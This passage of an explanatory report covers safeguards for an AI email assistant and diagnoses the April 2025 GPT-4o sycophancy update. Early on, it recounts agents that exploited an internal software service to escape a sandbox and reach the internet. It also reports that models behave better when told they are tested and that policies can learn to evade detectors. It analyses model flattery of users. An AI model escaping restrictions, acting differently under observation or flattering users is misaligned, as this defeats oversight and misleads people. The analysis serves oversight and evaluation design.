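The company can avoid many untested actions by releasing the email tool in stages. At first, the assistant may only save drafts, and the tenant decides whether to send them. Each time the tenant sends, edits or deletes a draft, the company gets a judgement about a real case. Later, the assistant might send routine messages, such as requests for a receipt, without approval, but threats of legal action would still need it.

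The number of reviewed cases limits how much the company can conclude. If labellers check 3,000 drafts and find no unauthorised threats, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the model sends 100,000 emails a month, that still allows up to about 100 unauthorised threats each month. Rare but serious actions may therefore need approval permanently.

OpenAI offers a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and can approve them. In preliminary tests on records from the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that its production software and instructions can reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in the same kind of test. Both results come from tests OpenAI designed after the incident, so they are weak evidence of how these safeguards would handle an unfamiliar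 failure.

A restriction works only if the assistant can't get around it. In July, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service for installing software, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. The company should therefore limit every system the assistant can reach, including those that seem unrelated to email.

An assistant that behaves well under review may also stop doing so once the review ends. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned model it was in a test reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well did. They tested only two models and are not confident in the result. Still, when the company lifts a restriction, it should keep checking a random sample of the assistant's actions.

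### Comparing the policy with a trusted one

Anomaly detection can flag actions that nobody thought to look for. Pan and colleagues propose comparing a new policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best available. As the new policy runs in the environment, the detector compares, at regular intervals, the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action in the current situation.

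One of their measures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It takes the average M of the two distributions P and Q, then averages their KL divergences from M:

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Suppose the trusted assistant would send a letter without approval 1% of the time and save a draft otherwise, while the new assistant would send it 40% of the time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is about 0.14 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. This measure suits new abilities because it stays finite even if the trusted assistant would never take the action, whereas KL divergence can be infinite.

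Pan and colleagues tested this on collections of 10 to 23 policies, which one of the researchers had labelled acceptable or problematic. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two groups apart (50% is chance level). One detector averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence over time, and the other uses the range of a related measure, the Hellinger distance.

| Task | Policies | Average divergence | Range of distance |
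|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured in one area | 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commuting time | 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost left out | 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

No detector did well on every task. The average divergence was little better than guessing for the stopped merging car, one of the most serious failures in the study. The samples are also very small. In the first row, three acceptable and seven problematic policies make only 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair moves the result by almost five points.

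The method has a more basic weakness with new abilities, because it treats improvements as anomalies too. If the trusted assistant cannot read a Polish contract, its choices are a poor standard for an assistant that can. Comparing only a few actions with serious effects, such as sending messages or deleting files, would reduce this problem. The company should also keep the detector out of training, since Pan and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

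### Pausing at capability thresholds

These remedies take time, and a policy can gain abilities during a single training run, so the company can decide in advance which findings will stop training or delay a release. For the tenants' assistant, these might include sending even one message without permission in the sandbox, or a type of action that appears in the logs but not in the labelled data.

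Developers need to test the assistant against the thresholds regularly, because some of the changes Pan and colleagues saw were sudden. If the assistant fails all of 60 attempts at a forbidden task, its success rate is probably below 5%, but that holds only for the version tested, so a version with a new tool or another month of training needs a new test. Setting the threshold well below the level of danger leaves some room for a jump in capability between tests.

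After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August 2026, its largest planned run was still on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and tests. A pause gives a company time to correct the reward and collect judgements. OpenAI also plans to set thresholds during reinforcement learning for when to contain a model, intervene in the current run or make changes before the next one. It has not published evidence on how well these thresholds work.

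The weeks before the incident show why someone must be responsible for acting on warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to the security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most serious alerts to pause the activity that triggered it if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

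Capability tests can themselves cause harm. OpenAI removed its products' normal safeguards to measure what its models could do, and the attack began during that test. The company should therefore secure the sandbox before testing and use imitation accounts, so that any unauthorised threats the assistant sends don't reach a real landlord.

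## A worked diagnosis of the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should have corrected them. OpenAI then published two accounts of what went wrong, naming several causes that may have acted together. This makes the case a good exercise for the four tests, although an outsider can only work out what they would have required.

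### What happened

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

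The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, more recent data and better use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations with the same user. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

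The checks before release gave mixed results. Offline evaluations, which use fixed test sets, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update anyway. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says more bluntly that OpenAI overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

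### More personal questions

OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had been a year earlier. It gives no figures, but the statement is evidence of some input shift.

Such a shift could matter because people may reward agreement more on personal questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how far responses in three public datasets of human comparisons agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to an open website compare answers, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points. If ChatGPT's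 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings resemble Chatbot Arena's votes, a rise in personal questions would increase the reward for misplaced agreement.

However, new inputs can't explain the sudden change. Personal use had grown over a year, but the model's behaviour changed within days and became more balanced again after the rollback, even though the users and their questions were largely the same.

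They may help explain a problem that existed before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March OpenAI's leaders received an influx of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails are anecdotal, but they suggest that an earlier version had a milder form of the same fault.

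### Quick and considered judgements

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. This describes a difference between people's immediate ratings and their later opinions. Someone may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up and think poorly of it a week later, and the same person might have done so two years earlier. OpenAI does not report that people's ratings of the same replies changed over time, so its account gives no evidence of judgement shift.

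There is good evidence that the two signals differ. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes experiments with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in 2026. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a conflict, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. A thumbs-up would record their preference but not their reduced willingness to make amends.

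Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that feedback favours agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people like replies that match their own beliefs. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from the people who wrote the prompts. The conjecture is untested, and the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared differ in too many other ways to settle it.

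Users also disagree with one another. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the online discussions it studied. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people missed the old model's manner that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

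### Training against the new reward

The account supports this cause best, since OpenAI trained the model on the new reward and the model's replies visibly changed. Some invented figures show how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose the total reward is

R = w · (main reward) + (1 − w) · (thumbs reward)

A flattering reply scores 0.3 less than a plain one on the main reward and 0.5 more on the thumbs reward. The reference policy flatters in 10% of replies, and β is 0.1. With w at 0.9, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.22, and the best policy flatters in 1.2% of replies. If each of three changes lowers w by 0.1, any one of them alone raises the share only to 2.7%, which a test could easily miss. All three together raise it to 12%, because w falls to 0.6 and flattery increases the combined reward whenever w is below 0.625.

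OpenAI has not published its weights. It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was, because the first post describes thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of shaping the model, while the second calls it an additional reward in this update. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before (Willison 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

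The thumbs reward may still have been accurate even though the replies had changed. If users gave the flattering replies more thumbs-ups, the reward predicted their ratings correctly, and the mistake was to train on those ratings so heavily. The A/B results suggest this, though they are too coarse to prove it. In that case, collecting new thumbs ratings on the changed replies, normally a good remedy for optimisation-induced shift, would only have confirmed that users liked flattery.

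Shapira and colleagues offer a test that needs no training run. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, wrote 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring of N ordinary replies, agreement became more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the others. OpenAI could have scored such replies with its old and new reward mixtures before training.

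The reward may still not be the whole explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase on one test, 11.7 points for the OLMo 3 model, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which follows preference training.

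These models have at most eight billion parameters, and their preference training did not use live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Some of their fine-tuning examples came from larger models that had been trained on preferences. The result is weak evidence about GPT-4o, but it is a good reason to test the version saved after supervised fine-tuning. If that version already flattered users as much as the released one did, the new reward would not be the cause.

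### Memory as context or as an action

By the rule for separating actions, which is to ask what a labeller would need to know, memory in this update is mainly new context, and so a form of input shift. A labeller who can read both the remembered facts and the reply can judge the reply in the usual way. Memory could still count as a capability gain, because it lets ChatGPT do something it could not do before. But saving a note that will influence later conversations would be a better candidate for a new action, because its effects come after the reply that a labeller sees. OpenAI doesn't suggest that such notes caused the problem.

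Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments show that context alone can make models more likely to agree inappropriately. They gave 14 models messages that invited such agreement, with and without a paragraph about the user. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, and every model became more agreeable. A different person's profile made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the matching profile added only 3.87 points.

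OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad increase. The two findings are compatible because the experiment used synthetic profiles and messages written to provoke agreement, while most real conversations may contain little for a model to agree with. OpenAI could have tested memory's effect by replaying the same conversations with the user's memory, with no memory, and with another user's memory.

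### Separating the causes

To separate new inputs from the new model, OpenAI could have run the old and new versions on prompts from spring 2024 and spring 2025, and had people who took their time judge the replies. Suppose personal questions rose from 5% to 20% of use. The old version flatters inappropriately in 2% of replies to ordinary questions and 10% of replies to personal ones, and the new version in 4% and 40%. The overall rates are then:

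| | 2024 prompts | 2025 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| New version | 5.8% | 11.2% |

The new inputs add 1.2 points under the old version and 5.4 under the new one, so their share of the increase again depends on the order in which the changes are counted. At these rates, about 180 replies from each version to 2025 prompts would have been enough to detect the difference. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so a shortage of data was probably not the obstacle.

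To separate the effects of the changes in the update, OpenAI could have trained versions that each left out one change. In the example with three changes, leaving out any one cuts flattery from 12% to 5.7%, so each could appear responsible for more than half of the increase. Training all eight combinations would show how the changes interact.

OpenAI has published no results of this kind. In its account, it says only that each change may have played a part, without estimating how much.

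| Explanation | Result that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More personal questions | The old version also flatters more on 2025 prompts | Considered labels on personal conversations |
| Changed judgements | The same people now rate the same old replies differently | Relabel old pairs or discount old labels |
| Quick ratings mislead | Quick and considered ratings of the same replies differ on the same day | Delayed or expert ratings |
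| Training against the new reward | A version trained without it flatters less | Restore the weight of the main reward |
| Memory | Replies flatter less when the memory is removed | Label replies with the memory visible, or withhold it where correction matters |

### What OpenAI's changes address

The rollback removed the new model, regardless of what had made it sycophantic. Most of the other measures in the second post are meant to detect problems before release. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These measures would probably have stopped the April update, but they don't correct a reward that favours flattery. An optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model early, could have the same flaw as the A/B tests if it collects only first impressions.

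The plan in OpenAI's first post to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction addresses the gap between quick and considered ratings, but OpenAI did not say how it would measure this satisfaction. It also promised a choice of personalities, which suits users with different tastes but could let those who most need correction choose a flattering one.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on fixed test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. The fall in real use is the stronger evidence, though OpenAI doesn't say whether that measurement was independent of the score used in training. If it wasn't, the model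 may partly have learned what the scorer overlooks. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critic accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement for now but warns that training against it could make it harder to notice.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with users' false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of each agreeing reply:

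λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. If β is 0.1 and every agreeing reply scores 0.2 more than every correcting one, the penalty must be 0.2. If instead half the agreeing replies score 0.4 more and the other half score the same as the corrections, the average gap is still 0.2, but the penalty must be 0.33 because training concentrates on the highest-scoring replies.

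The correction needs a detector of agreement that stays reliable while a policy is trained against it. It also does not remove the sycophancy already in the reference policy, which could be most of the problem if Yang and colleagues' results hold for larger models.

OpenAI later addressed personal conversations as well. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising and responding to distress for an October 2025 update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%.

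### Sycophancy in models of 2026

Newer models appear less sycophantic on their developers' own tests. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of its Claude models, which scores them from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, averaged 1.60 over about 4,000 automated investigations, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The improvement is small, and the scale can't be compared with OpenAI's.

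In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, the rate of inappropriate agreement without any profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. A matching profile added 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, a model from 2026, and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. The average rate across all 14 models was 14.0% when the user's message signalled openness to disagreement and 34.2% when it signalled little openness, so a test that uses only receptive users would seriously understate the problem.
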